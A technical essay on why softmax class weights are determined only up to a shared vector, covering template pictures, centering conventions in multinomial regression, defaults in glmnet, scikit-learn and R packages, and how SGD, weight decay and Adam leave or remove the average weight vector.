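The cat, lynx and truck classifier meets the condition as fitted, and the average cat, (2, 0, 0), coincides with the cat template. Subtracting the lynx vector from every row changes the cat template to (0, 0, −2) and the lynx template to (0, 0, 0). The squared distance from the average cat is then 8 to the cat template and 4 to the lynx template. The lynx template is now the nearest, although the model still gives cat a probability of 0.87.

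Adding a shared vector v to every class's weights changes the bias that the condition requires by −w_k·v − ½‖v‖². The second term is the same for all classes, but the first usually isn't, so the scores usually stop matching the distances. They still match only if w_k·v is the same for every class, meaning that v is perpendicular to all the pairwise differences between class weight vectors.

Requiring the match does not determine the templates in a typical image classifier. If the differences between one class's weight vector and each of the others are linearly independent, adding some shared vector v to every class's weights turns the softmax classifier into a nearest-template classifier with the same probabilities. Finding v means solving K − 1 linear equations for its D entries. With ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, there are nine equations and 3,072 unknowns, so the solutions fill a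 space of 3,063 dimensions.

In the small example, adding (5, 5, 0) to every row gives a cat template of (7, 5, 0), with a high value for wheels. The squared distances from the average cat are 50 to the cat template, 54 to the lynx template and 58 to the truck template, so the cat template is still the nearest. Similarly, removing the part of the face that lies along the nine pairwise differences would normally leave a recognisable portrait. Adding that portrait to all ten templates would not change the predictions or which template is nearest.

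### What the plotting code adds

Weights can be negative and have no natural brightness, so the programmer must choose how to display them. *Softmax exercise* drops the biases, finds the smallest and largest weights in the whole matrix, and stretches that range to the values from 0 to 255. Since all ten pictures share one scale, a pixel that is brighter in the horse picture than in the deer picture has a larger weight for horse. But a weight of zero can appear as any shade, so a viewer can't tell the sign of a weight from the picture. Adding a plain blue image to every row would turn the red car purple, but adding the same number to every weight in the matrix doesn't change the pictures.

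Other code scales each picture separately. The plotting function in Deep Learning Tutorials, a set of programming lessons, stretches each row to the range from 0 to 1 by default. The lessons use it for the weights of hidden units. If an analyst applied it to two classes, one with weights from −1 to 1 and the other with weights from −0.1 to 0.3, a weight of 0.3 would become 0.65 in the first picture and 1 in the second, and a weight of zero would become 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Faint patterns would look as vivid as strong ones. Adding the same vector to both classes' weights leaves the difference between them unchanged, but after this scaling, subtracting one picture from the other no longer gives that difference.

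In a map that colours positive weights red and negative weights blue, each pixel's colour depends on the shared vector added to every class's weights. Changing that vector can turn a pixel that is red in all ten maps blue in some of them, without changing the predictions.

### A template that never wins

A picture can also look like a sensible template for a class that the model never predicts. Imagine a classifier without biases that has classes for horse, donkey and mule, in which the mule's weight vector is exactly the average of the other two. Its picture would be a plausible animal halfway between them. But its logit is also the average of theirs:

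z_mule = ½(z_horse + z_donkey).

The mule's logit is the average of the horse's and the donkey's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the horse's logit is 4 and the donkey's is 1, the mule's is 2.5. At best the three classes tie, so the mule's probability can't exceed one third on any image, including an image of its own template.

A bias can let the mule class win. If its bias is 1 and the other classes have none, its logit is higher than the horse and donkey logits whenever those two differ by less than 2. Under the nearest-template condition, if no two templates are identical, every class wins at its own template because its distance there is zero. Pictures that leave out the biases cannot show which of these situations holds.

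The mule is the simplest case of a general result for classifiers without biases. In these classifiers, a class can never be the top prediction if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other class weight vectors. Demeter and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) restate it in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the other vectors, with nonnegative weights a_j that sum to one. If w_k is such an average, then z_k is the same average of the other logits and cannot exceed the largest of them.

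The shared vector makes no difference here. Because the a_j sum to one,

Σ_j a_j (w_j + v) = w_k + v,

so a vector inside the hull stays inside. Thus one fact about a class's position among the others, that it can never win, survives every shift, even though the picture of the class can change completely.

For classifiers with biases, Grivas and colleagues look for an input x that satisfies

(w_j − w_k)·x + (b_j − b_k) < 0

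for every other class j. A standard method for systems of linear inequalities, linear programming, either finds such an input or proves that none exists. The test uses only differences between classes, so it too gives the same answer after any shift.

To save time, they first run a quick search that applies the template idea by using the class's own weight vector as the first trial input. For the language models, which treat every word or word fragment in a vocabulary as a class, the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per class on average. For some translation models, it took thousands of steps for certain classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would move the starting point of the search but could not change whether there is an input for which the class scores highest.

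A check of 7 language models and 143 translation models, which assumed that no input feature exceeds 100 in size, found classes that could never win in only 13 of the translation models. Most of these classes were rare or garbled word fragments that should hardly affect a translation. Such classes can arise when there are many more classes than features, such as 30,000 word fragments and 1,024 features. Every class can win if the number of features is at least the number of classes minus one and the differences between one class's weight vector and each of the others are linearly independent. A CIFAR-10 classifier on raw pixels, with ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, is therefore very unlikely to have a class that can never win.

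### Pictures of differences

An analyst who wants a picture that the predictions support can subtract one template from another. The face cancels when the deer template is subtracted from the horse template. Zero also becomes meaningful in a red-blue map of the difference, because the brightness of a white pixel does not affect the odds between horse and deer. Extra brightness at a red pixel raises the odds of horse over deer if all other pixels are held fixed. Horses are not necessarily brighter than deer at that pixel, since the weight may instead cancel noise from the pixels around it.

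Subtracting the average of all ten templates also removes the face, and gives one picture per class instead of one per pair. But each picture combines a class's comparisons with all the others. Suppose that, at one pixel, the horse's weight is 1 higher than those of the four vehicle classes, equal to those of bird, cat, dog and frog, and 0.5 lower than the deer's. The pixel's weight in the mean-centered horse picture is (4 − 0.5)/10 = 0.35, so it counts towards horse, even though brightening it makes deer more likely relative to horse.

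## Multinomial regression and the choice of centering convention

Statisticians and economists call the softmax classifier the multinomial logit model and its weights coefficients. They had to deal with the shared vector long before anyone displayed class weights as pictures. They publish the coefficients in tables, and readers expect one number for each class and feature.

Tutz, Pößnecker and Uhlmann (2012), in *Variable Selection in General Multinomial Logit Models*, explain the ambiguity as economists do. Each person attaches a utility to every option, such as each party in an election, and picks the option with the highest utility. A utility is a linear function of the person's characteristics plus a random term. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are the softmax of the linear parts. Adding the same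 amount to every utility changes nobody's choice, so we can learn only differences in utility from choice data.

*Simplex-based Multinomial Logistic Regression with Diverging Numbers of Categories and Covariates* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two customary ways to choose a single table of weights. Analysts either fix the weights of one class at zero, as in work from 1972 onwards, or make the weights of all classes sum to zero, as in work from 2000 onwards. One could also subtract the median weight or an average weighted by class frequency.

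To see how much the choice matters, suppose a model uses a single feature x, the distance to work in units of 5 km, to predict whether people walk, take the bus or drive. The weights are 0 for walking, 1 for the bus and 3 for driving, and the biases are 0, −1 and −4. Of the commuters in the data, 20% walk, 20% take the bus and 60% drive.

| Convention | Amount subtracted | Walk | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
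| Walking as reference class | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Car as reference class | 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Weights sum to zero | 4/3 | −4/3 | −1/3 | 5/3 |
| Median weight is zero | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Frequency-weighted average is zero | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

All five rows give the same predictions, but the bus weight is positive in one, zero in another and negative in the other three. Every entry is also shift-invariant, so two analysts who follow the same convention will get the same values. However, shift invariance gives them no basis for choosing a convention.

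### What a coefficient is relative to

With reference class r, the coefficient vector of class k is the difference w_k − w_r, so each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of k against r when the feature increases by one. With walking as the reference, the bus coefficient of 1 means that another 5 km multiplies the odds of bus against walking by e, or about 2.7. Comparing the car with the bus requires subtracting their coefficients, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Fu and colleagues object that the choice of reference is subjective and becomes more confusing as the number of classes grows. This is a serious problem with a thousand classes of photographs, but less so in a commuting study where walking is an obvious baseline.

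If the weights sum to zero, each one is an entry of a mean-centered weight vector. The centered logit equals log p_k minus the average of log p_j, so

log(p_k / G) = (w_k − m)·x + (b_k − b̄), where G = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_K)^(1/K).

Here m is the average weight vector, b̄ is the average bias, and G is the geometric mean of the class probabilities. A mean-centered weight measures how a feature changes the probability of class k relative to G. At 2.5 km, the commuter model gives probabilities of 0.592 for walking, 0.359 for the bus and 0.049 for the car, so G is 0.218. At 10 km the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and G is 0.245. The ratio of the bus probability to G falls from 1.65 to 1, which means it is multiplied by 0.61. The mean-centered bus weight of −1/3 gives the same factor, since the distance increases by 7.5 km, or 1.5 units, and exp(−1/3 × 1.5) = 0.61.

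The geometric mean is an odd thing to compare a class with, because an option that hardly anyone chooses influences it as much as the most popular one. If the car's probability at 2.5 km were a thousand times smaller and the other two stayed about the same, G would be about ten times smaller. *Ridge Estimation for Multinomial Logit Models with Symmetric Side Constraints* (Zahid and Tutz, 2009) calls the geometric mean the "median" response, but it is unrelated to the median of the weights.

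Zahid and Tutz also give formulas for converting between reference-class coefficients and mean-centered weights. In a model with three classes, the mean-centered weight of a non-reference class is two thirds of its own coefficient minus one third of the other non-reference class's coefficient. For the bus, this is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. In the other direction, the coefficient is twice the class's mean-centered weight plus that of the other non-reference class, which for the bus is 2 × (−1/3) + 5/3 = 1. The biases convert in the same way.

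Fu and colleagues avoid an explicit sum-to-zero constraint by assigning each class to a corner of a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The model learns K − 1 numbers per feature instead of K, and the weight of a class is the dot product of these numbers with the class's corner. Because the corners sum to zero, the weights do too. This treats all classes alike, but each weight is still relative to the geometric mean of the class probabilities.

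The median convention subtracts the median of the K class weights from every class's weight, separately for each feature. In the commuter example, weights are then relative to the bus. With several features, the class in the middle can differ from one feature to the next, so classes may be compared with a composite vector that matches no single class. In the cat, lynx and truck example, the composite is the cat's vector, so the cat gets a weight of zero on every feature. If the number of classes is even, any value between the two middle weights is a median, so the convention doesn't fully determine the weights.

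Weighting by class frequency replaces the plain average with Σ_j π_j w_j, where π_j is the share of the data in class j. A coefficient is then relative to the geometric mean p_1^π_1 × … × p_K^π_K, in which common classes count for more. Analysts can adopt this convention unintentionally, because subtracting each feature's overall average before fitting the Gaussian classifier has exactly this effect on the weights.

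### Marginal effects

None of these tables shows directly whether a longer distance makes people more likely to take the bus. For that, an analyst needs the marginal effect, the rate at which p_k changes with a feature while the other features stay fixed. Start from

log p_k = z_k − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Differentiating the last term gives each class's weight vector multiplied by exp(z_j) and divided by the normalising sum, which is p_j w_j summed over the classes. Since the derivative of log p_k is the derivative of p_k divided by p_k,

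∂p_k/∂x = p_k (w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j).

The average in the bracket uses the model's current probabilities, so the formula in effect recenters the weights at each input. The table shows the consequence for the commuter model, with changes in percentage points per extra kilometre.

| Distance | Average weight Σ_j p_j w_j | Walk | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km | 0.51 | −6.0 | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| 10 km | 2.24 | −4.0 | −6.1 | +10.1 |

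At 2.5 km the main alternative to the bus is walking, which has a lower weight, so the bus's probability rises with distance. At 10 km the main alternative is the car, which has a higher weight, so the bus's probability falls. The bus weight minus the average weight is p_walk − 2p_car, so the sign changes where walking is twice as probable as driving. This happens at about 5.5 km, where the bus's probability peaks at 42%.

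The same pattern holds for any number of classes. As one feature increases, the probability-weighted average of the class weights on it rises at a rate equal to their variance under the current probabilities. This average climbs from the lowest class weight to the highest, crossing each value in between once. The classes with the highest weight on the feature therefore always gain probability, and those with the lowest always lose it. The probability of every other class rises to a single peak and then falls, although the peak may lie outside the range of the data. With 1,000 classes that all have different weights on a feature, the marginal effect has a fixed sign for only two.

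A zero coefficient also does not mean that a feature has no effect on a class's probability. Tutz and colleagues point out that a single non-zero coefficient changes the probability of every class. If the commuter weights were 0 for walking, 0 for the bus and 3 for the car, a longer distance would still reduce the probabilities of walking and taking the bus, because the probability of taking the car would rise and the three must sum to 1.

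Each convention also corresponds to the formula's bracket, which is the marginal effect without the factor p_k, at particular class probabilities. A mean-centered weight is the bracket's value at an input where all classes are equally probable, and a frequency-weighted one is its value where the probabilities match the class frequencies. A reference-class coefficient is the value the bracket approaches as the reference class takes nearly all the probability. Such inputs may not exist. No distance makes walking, the bus and the car equally probable, so the mean-centered bus weight of −1/3 describes a case that never occurs in the model.

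Averaging the marginal effects over the people in the data gives a single figure per class that describes actual cases, but it can hide a sign change. If 63% of commuters lived 2.5 km from work and the rest 10 km, the average effect of distance on the probability of taking the bus would be almost zero, even though distance has a large effect in both groups, in opposite directions.

### A penalty chooses between the mean and the median

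Many analysts never choose a convention, because they add a penalty on large weights to the training objective and the penalty makes the choice for them. A ridge penalty adds up the squared weights, and a lasso penalty adds up their absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The elastic net mixes the two. For a single weight β it is

½(1 − α)β² + α|β|,

so α = 0 gives pure ridge and α = 1 pure lasso.

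Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, worked out what the elastic net does to the shared vector. Subtracting a vector from every class's weights leaves the fit to the data unchanged but usually changes the penalty. The best fit must therefore use the subtraction that makes the penalty smallest. The penalty is a sum over features, so each feature can be treated separately. If the K classes have weights β_1, …, β_K on a feature, the task is to find the number t that minimises

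Σ_k [½(1 − α)(β_k − t)² + α|β_k − t|].

They prove that the best t always lies between the mean and the median of the K weights. It equals the mean for pure ridge and a median for pure lasso.

The two endpoints are standard facts, since the mean minimises the sum of squared distances and a median minimises the sum of absolute distances. For the cases in between, set the derivative to zero and solve for t, which gives

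t = mean + (1/K) × α/(1 − α) × Σ_k s_k,

where s_k is 1 if β_k lies above t and −1 if it lies below. (If β_k equals t, s_k can be any number from −1 to 1.) Suppose that the mean is no larger than the median. If t were above the median, at least half of the weights would lie below t, so the sum of the s_k would be zero or negative and t could not exceed the mean. That is a contradiction, because the mean is no larger than the median. If t were below the mean, it would also be below the median, so at least half of the weights would lie above t. The sum would then be zero or positive, and t could not be below the mean. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a mean above the median.

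A feature with weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) across five classes has a mean weight of 1 and a median of 0. Ridge subtracts the mean and gives (−1, −1, −1, −1, 4), which lowers the sum of squares from 25 to 20. Lasso leaves the weights unchanged, because subtracting the mean would raise the sum of absolute values from 5 to 8. The elastic net with an equal mixture of the two penalties (α = 0.5) subtracts 0.4 and gives (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 4.6). When α is 0.625 or higher, the elastic net also leaves the weights unchanged.

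That threshold depends on the size of the weights. If the fifth weight were 50 instead of 5, the elastic net would subtract a nonzero amount for any α below about 0.94, since squares grow faster than absolute values. The same α can therefore center one feature's weights near their mean and another's at their median, so an analyst can't infer from α alone what a given weight is relative to.

The theorem compares weight matrices that give identical predictions. A ridge fit and a lasso fit of the same data usually give different predictions, because the two penalties also shrink the pairwise differences, and do so in different ways. The two fits therefore usually differ by more than a shared vector.

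### Negative weights without a confusable class

Under a ridge penalty, the class weights on each feature sum to zero, so a feature with a positive weight for one class must have a negative weight for another, whether or not the two classes are easy to confuse. For example, the row (−1, −1, −1, −1, 4) means only that the feature's weight for the last class is 5 higher than its weight for each of the other four. The negative weights are not evidence that the feature counts against any of those four classes in particular.

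Negative weights of this kind are tiny if only one class in a large label set uses the feature. With a weight of 5 in one of 1,000 classes, ridge centering leaves 4.995 there and −0.005 everywhere else. The negative weights are larger when many classes share the feature. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and each breed has a weight of 5 on a dog feature while all other classes have 0. The mean is 0.6, so the breeds get 4.4 and the other 880 classes get −0.6. The teapot class then has a negative weight on the dog feature, although the model has no special difficulty telling teapots from dogs. The wolf class also gets −0.6, so the sign of the weight doesn't show whether a class looks like a dog.

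The teapot's weight depends partly on how finely someone divided up the dogs. Start with 881 classes, only one of which is "dog", with a weight of 5 on the feature and a bias b. Replace it with 120 breeds that all copy its weights and have a bias of b − log 120. The breeds' exponentials add up to the old one,

120 × exp(w·x + b − log 120) = exp(w·x + b),

so the teapot's probability stays the same on every image. But the mean weight rises from 5/881, or about 0.006, to 0.6, and the teapot's mean-centered weight goes from −0.006 to −0.6.

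Weighting the average by class frequency avoids this. If dogs make up 12% of the photographs, the weighted average is 0.6 before and after the split. But it depends on the mix of photographs, and would be 1.2 if dogs made up 24% of them. The median is 0 before and after the split, but it can change abruptly. With 499 breeds among 1,000 classes it is 0, and with 501 it is 5. Subtracting a median of 5 gives each breed a weight of 0 and the teapot a weight of −5. The difference between a breed's weight and the teapot's is 5 in every case.

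### When the convention changes the model

Applying a convention to a fitted model doesn't change its predictions, but applying it before fitting with a penalty can, because the penalty then acts on different numbers. With walking as the reference class, the squared commuter coefficients add up to 0 + 1 + 9 = 10. With the bus as the reference they add up to 5, and with the car to 13. Ridge would therefore shrink the same differences by different amounts depending on the arbitrary choice of reference class. Zahid and Tutz raise this objection and note that the estimates still disagree after conversion to a common reference. They recommend penalizing the weights that sum to zero.

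Their recommendation treats all classes equally, which is easiest to see by rewriting the sum of squares. For any set of weights on one feature with mean m,

Σ_k (w_k − m)² = (1/K) Σ_{j<k} (w_j − w_k)²,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of classes. For the commuters both sides equal 14/3. Ridge on mean-centered weights is therefore a penalty on all pairwise differences at once.

In simulations with three classes, five independent features and 30 observations, Zahid and Tutz found that this kind of ridge penalty lowered the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities to 0.098, from 0.136 without a penalty. The gain comes from shrinking the weights rather than from the choice of convention, since every convention gives the same probabilities without a penalty.

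Tutz and colleagues describe a further problem with applying a lasso penalty to reference-class coefficients. A coefficient of zero means that the feature has the same effect on the class as on the reference class, so a different reference can produce different zeros. For example, the weights (0, 0, 3) have one non-zero coefficient relative to walking, but two, −3 and −3, relative to the car. An analyst who treats the zeros as a list of features the model doesn't use could therefore get a different list by changing the reference class.

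Tutz and colleagues instead penalize the length of the vector that holds all of a feature's coefficients, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This penalty removes a feature either for every class or for none. If all of a feature's coefficients are zero with one reference class, then every class has the same weight on that feature, and the coefficients are zero with any other reference too. This makes the zeros much easier to interpret. But the penalty still depends on the reference class. In the commuter example, the length is √10 with walking as the reference and √13 with the car, so refitting with a new reference could change the estimates.

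### What common software does by default

The R package glmnet, which Friedman and colleagues introduced, gives every class its own coefficient vector. By default it uses pure lasso with a separate penalty on each coefficient, so by the theorem the weights follow the median convention. It never penalizes the intercepts (the biases), and the 2010 algorithm makes them sum to zero. A single table can therefore contain coefficients relative to the median and intercepts relative to the mean.

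glmnet also offers a grouped penalty, which penalizes the length of the vector of a feature's K coefficients. Of all the constants that could be subtracted from every coefficient, the mean makes this vector shortest. Switching from the default to the grouped option therefore also changes the centering convention from median to mean, even though both are versions of the lasso.

scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a ridge penalty by default, with strength setting C = 1.0. For three or more classes, the default solver fits the softmax model and returns one row of weights per class. The penalty makes these rows sum to zero, up to the precision at which the solver stops. Reweighting rare classes doesn't change this, because it affects how much each example counts in the loss but not the penalty. For two classes, *LogisticRegression* returns a single row, the difference between the two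 weight vectors.

According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* replaces C with its inverse, alpha, in version 1.10 and keeps ridge as the default. This alpha sets the strength of the penalty, whereas alpha in glmnet sets the mixture of ridge and lasso. An analyst who uses alpha = 1 in both programs gets ridge in scikit-learn and lasso in glmnet, so the two sets of weights have different zero points.

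The function multinom in R's nnet package uses the first class as the reference and sets its coefficients to zero, according to R Documentation's *Fit Multinomial Log-linear Models*. Yee, who wrote the R package VGAM, warns that it uses the last class instead, so the two programs print different coefficients. R sorts class names alphabetically unless the user specifies an order, so the bus is the reference class in nnet and walking is the reference class in VGAM. UCLA OARC's tutorial *Multinomial logistic regression* sensibly has the user choose the baseline before running multinom.

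The table shows what each program would return for the commuter data when the penalties in glmnet and scikit-learn are too small to noticeably affect the predictions.

| Software | Default convention | Walk | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glmnet | Median (lasso) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| scikit-learn | Weights sum to zero (ridge) | −4/3 | −1/3 | 5/3 |
| nnet | First class is the reference | −1 | 0 | 2 |
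| VGAM | Last class is the reference | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rows for glmnet and nnet agree only because the bus has the median coefficient and also comes first alphabetically. If the data set labelled the car "automobile", nnet would use the car as the reference class and return −3 for walking and −2 for the bus, while the glmnet row would stay the same.

Setting C to infinity in scikit-learn removes the penalty. Weight matrices that differ only by a vector added to every class's weights then have the same training objective value, so the matrix returned depends on where the solver starts and what steps it takes.

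## Which shared vector gradient training leaves behind

Neural network training usually starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps that lower the loss. The trained network has a specific weight matrix, so the average of its class weight vectors, m, also has a specific value. No prediction depends on m, so only the starting weights and the training steps determine it. If m is close to zero, the raw weights are already nearly mean-centered, while a large m means that every class's weights contain the same extra pattern.

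### Gradients that cancel across classes

Take one training example with feature vector h and correct class t. In a deep network, h is the output of the last hidden layer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The derivative of L with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k. Since z_k = w_k·h + b_k, the gradient for the weights of class k is

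∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h.

A training step moves the weights against the gradient. The correct class's weights therefore move towards h, and the other classes' weights move away from it in proportion to their probabilities. Both the p_k and the y_k sum to one, so

Σ_k (p_k − y_k) h = (1 − 1) h = 0.

In the cat, lynx and truck example, the average cat has features (2, 0, 0) and probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for lynx and 0.016 for truck. With a learning rate (the multiplier for the gradient) of 0.5, one step on this picture raises the cat's fur weight by 0.133 and lowers the lynx's by 0.117 and the truck's by 0.016. The changes add up to zero, so the average fur weight across the three classes stays at 4/3.

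Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients over a small random batch of examples and uses the same learning rate for every class, so its steps also sum to zero across classes. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a weighted sum of all gradients so far, which sums to zero as well. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) concludes that SGD, with or without momentum, keeps the average weight vector at its initial value. Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target, doesn't change this because the targets still sum to one.

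The average class weight vector gives one conserved number per feature, or D in total, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has no other independent conserved numbers. This total matches the number of free directions in the shared vector.

Whether gradient training conserves the average weight vector depends on the loss. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) compares cross-entropy with squared error, which penalises the difference between each logit and a target value. In its simplified analysis, the average stays fixed under cross-entropy but decays to zero under squared error. A sigmoid head doesn't conserve the average either, because its separate probabilities need not sum to one.

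The hidden layers don't respond to m. Their training signal is the gradient for h,

Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k,

and adding v to every w_k adds v times zero. Suppose someone adds the photograph of a face to all ten rows of an image classifier's starting weights. With SGD and no penalty on large weights, the face would still be there after training, and apart from rounding errors the network would otherwise be identical to one trained without it.

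Under plain gradient descent, the shared vector is left over from the random starting weights and contains no information about the data. This undermines one possible defence of reading a class's weight vector as a detector for that class, which is that training settled on a particular shared vector because it describes the classes.

### The size of the starting average

Programs usually draw each initial weight independently from a distribution with mean zero. If that distribution has variance σ², each entry of m, the average of the K class weight vectors, has variance σ²/K. So m is shorter than a typical class weight vector by a factor of √K, or about 32% as long for 10 classes and 3% as long for 1,000.

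These percentages describe the weights before training. If training makes the class weight vectors three times as long and leaves m unchanged, the figure for 10 classes falls to about 11%. If all the weights start at zero, m is zero too, and SGD produces mean-centered weights without any penalty.

### Weight decay removes what is left

Most training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. For SGD, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty, which favours class weight vectors with a mean of zero. The gradients of the softmax cross-entropy loss sum to zero across classes, so under plain SGD only weight decay changes this mean. It multiplies the mean by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so centering takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps.

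Let η be the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The gradient for class k becomes (p_k − y_k)h + λw_k. Averaged over the classes, the first part cancels, and one step without momentum changes m to

m − ηλm = (1 − ηλ) m.

Weight decay shrinks both m and the differences between classes, but the gradient of the loss rebuilds only the differences, because they improve the predictions.

With momentum β, each gradient keeps acting in later steps, with a total weight of 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). After T steps, the remaining fraction of m is therefore about

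exp(−ηλT / (1 − β)).

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard recipe for it uses a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and decay of 10⁻⁴. With 256 photographs per step, it makes 30 passes through the data, or about 150,000 steps, before it first cuts the learning rate. The average class weight vector shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 10⁻⁴ per step, so by then it is down to e⁻¹⁵, or 3 ten-millionths, of its starting length. It started at 3% of the length of a single class weight vector, so what remains is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. For practical purposes, the raw weights of such a network should already be mean-centered.

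The fraction of the starting average that remains depends heavily on the training settings. Without momentum, the same 150,000 steps would leave e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%, of it. If an engineer reuses the network for ten new classes, replacing the last layer and training for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with the same momentum and decay, the exponent is only −0.01 and 99% of the new layer's starting average remains. With ten classes, that average starts at 32% of the length of a class's weights.

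### Why Adam moves the average

Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimizer that uses a separate step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies by the learning rate. Because the divisor can differ between classes, the resulting changes may not sum to zero across classes, even if they did before the division.

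The first step shows this most clearly. After a correction for starting at zero, the two running averages equal the gradient and its square, so the division leaves only the gradient's sign. For the average cat picture, Adam raises the cat's fur weight by η and lowers the lynx's and the truck's by η each, so the average of the three falls by η/3. With 1,000 classes, one weight would rise and 999 would fall, and the average would fall by 0.998η.

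In later steps, the drift depends on how much the divisors differ between classes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this in language models, where every token (a word or word fragment) is a class. The running average of the squared gradient for each token was roughly proportional to the token's frequency in the text, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens relative to common ones.

Suppose three classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, and an untrained model gives each a probability of one third. If we ignore differences between the feature vectors, the average updates for the three classes are proportional to 0.467, −0.233 and −0.233, which add up to zero. The square roots of their average squared gradients are proportional to 0.61, 0.38 and 0.38. Dividing the updates by these gives 0.76, −0.61 and −0.61, which no longer add up to zero, so the average across classes falls. On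 data with equally common classes, such as CIFAR-10, the divisors should be more alike and the average should drift less.

The loss does not bring the average weight vector m back once it has moved. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that cross-entropy does not correct a common shift of the logits, and suggests that optimizer noise can make the shift wander. Under plain SGD, though, the random choice of training examples can't move m, because the class gradients sum to zero in every batch.

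### How large the shared vector becomes

The best measurements come from language models, whose class weight vectors are called output embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens of web text, three times for each combination. They also trained models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters once per setting, on 26 to 210 billion tokens.

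For each setting, they compared Adam with their own variant, Coupled Adam, which replaces the tokens' separate squared-gradient averages with one average over the whole vocabulary. All tokens then have the same divisor, so the changes cancel again. The table shows the length of m divided by the average length of a token's weight vector.

| Parameters | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.67–0.82 | 0.01–0.03 |
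| 355 million | 0.67–0.82 | 0.01–0.02 |
| 760 million | 0.63–0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.43–0.45 | 0.03–0.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 0.40–0.41 | 0.06–0.14 |

When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings of the smallest model by SGD with momentum, the ratio was 0.01 to 0.02. Independent starting weights for about 50,000 tokens would give 0.004, so the average barely moved. It can still move in these models because the same vectors also represent the input tokens, which adds gradients that do not cancel. They suspect that this also explains the remaining shift under Coupled Adam, but they did not test it.

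If all the vectors in a model had the same length, the shared vector would make up 67% (0.82²) of each one's squared length at a ratio of 0.82, and 16% at a ratio of 0.40. The ratio rose with the amount of training data in the three smaller models but hardly changed in the two larger ones.

The shared vector also distorts comparisons between classes. Analysts often judge how similar two classes are by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, but a large shared vector makes all the weight vectors point in nearly the same direction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk checked whether these similarities agreed with people's ratings of how related two words are. For the smallest model with the most data, the correlation was 0.05 with Adam and 0.57 with Coupled Adam. This comparison does not isolate the effect of m, because the two optimizers also produce different pairwise differences. Repeating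 the test after subtracting m from the Adam-trained weights would have isolated it.

### Subtracting the average during training

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, 2026) subtracted the average output embedding from every output embedding after each training step. In exact arithmetic, this changes no probability, loss or gradient. They compared it with five alternatives, including no intervention and weight decay, at five model sizes and seven learning rates, with and without shared input and output embeddings. This took 420 training runs of 13.1 billion tokens each.

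At high learning rates, m grew large in the models without centering, and some of those runs failed. Stollenwerk and colleagues measured a method's sensitivity to the learning rate by how far the final loss lay above its best value, averaged over the seven rates. For the largest model with separate input and output vectors, this average was 0.412 without intervention, 0.253 with weight decay and 0.061 with centering.

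Centering can help only because computers round numbers. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128, where the first class has a probability of 0.142. The 16-bit format they used for training can represent only whole numbers just above 128, so it rounds 128.5 to 128, and the probability falls to 0.091. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding gives 0.5 and 0, which the format can represent exactly.

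Weight decay was much less effective here than the ImageNet calculation might suggest. A decay strength of 10⁻⁴ per step would shrink the average to a small fraction of its starting value over 100,000 steps if nothing else changed it. But Adam keeps adding to m, so decay can only hold m at the size where it removes as much per step as Adam adds. The amount Adam adds grows with the learning rate, whereas the decay in this experiment did not. An analyst therefore can't assume that weight decay has centered the weights of a network trained with Adam.

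### When rounding breaks the cancellation

Rounding can also shift the average in image classifiers. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained networks for a very long time without weight decay, many of them on CIFAR-10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds all the others by about 16. That class's gradient then becomes zero, while the other classes keep tiny gradients that push their weights away from h. The gradients no longer sum to zero, so m drifts opposite to the average feature vector.

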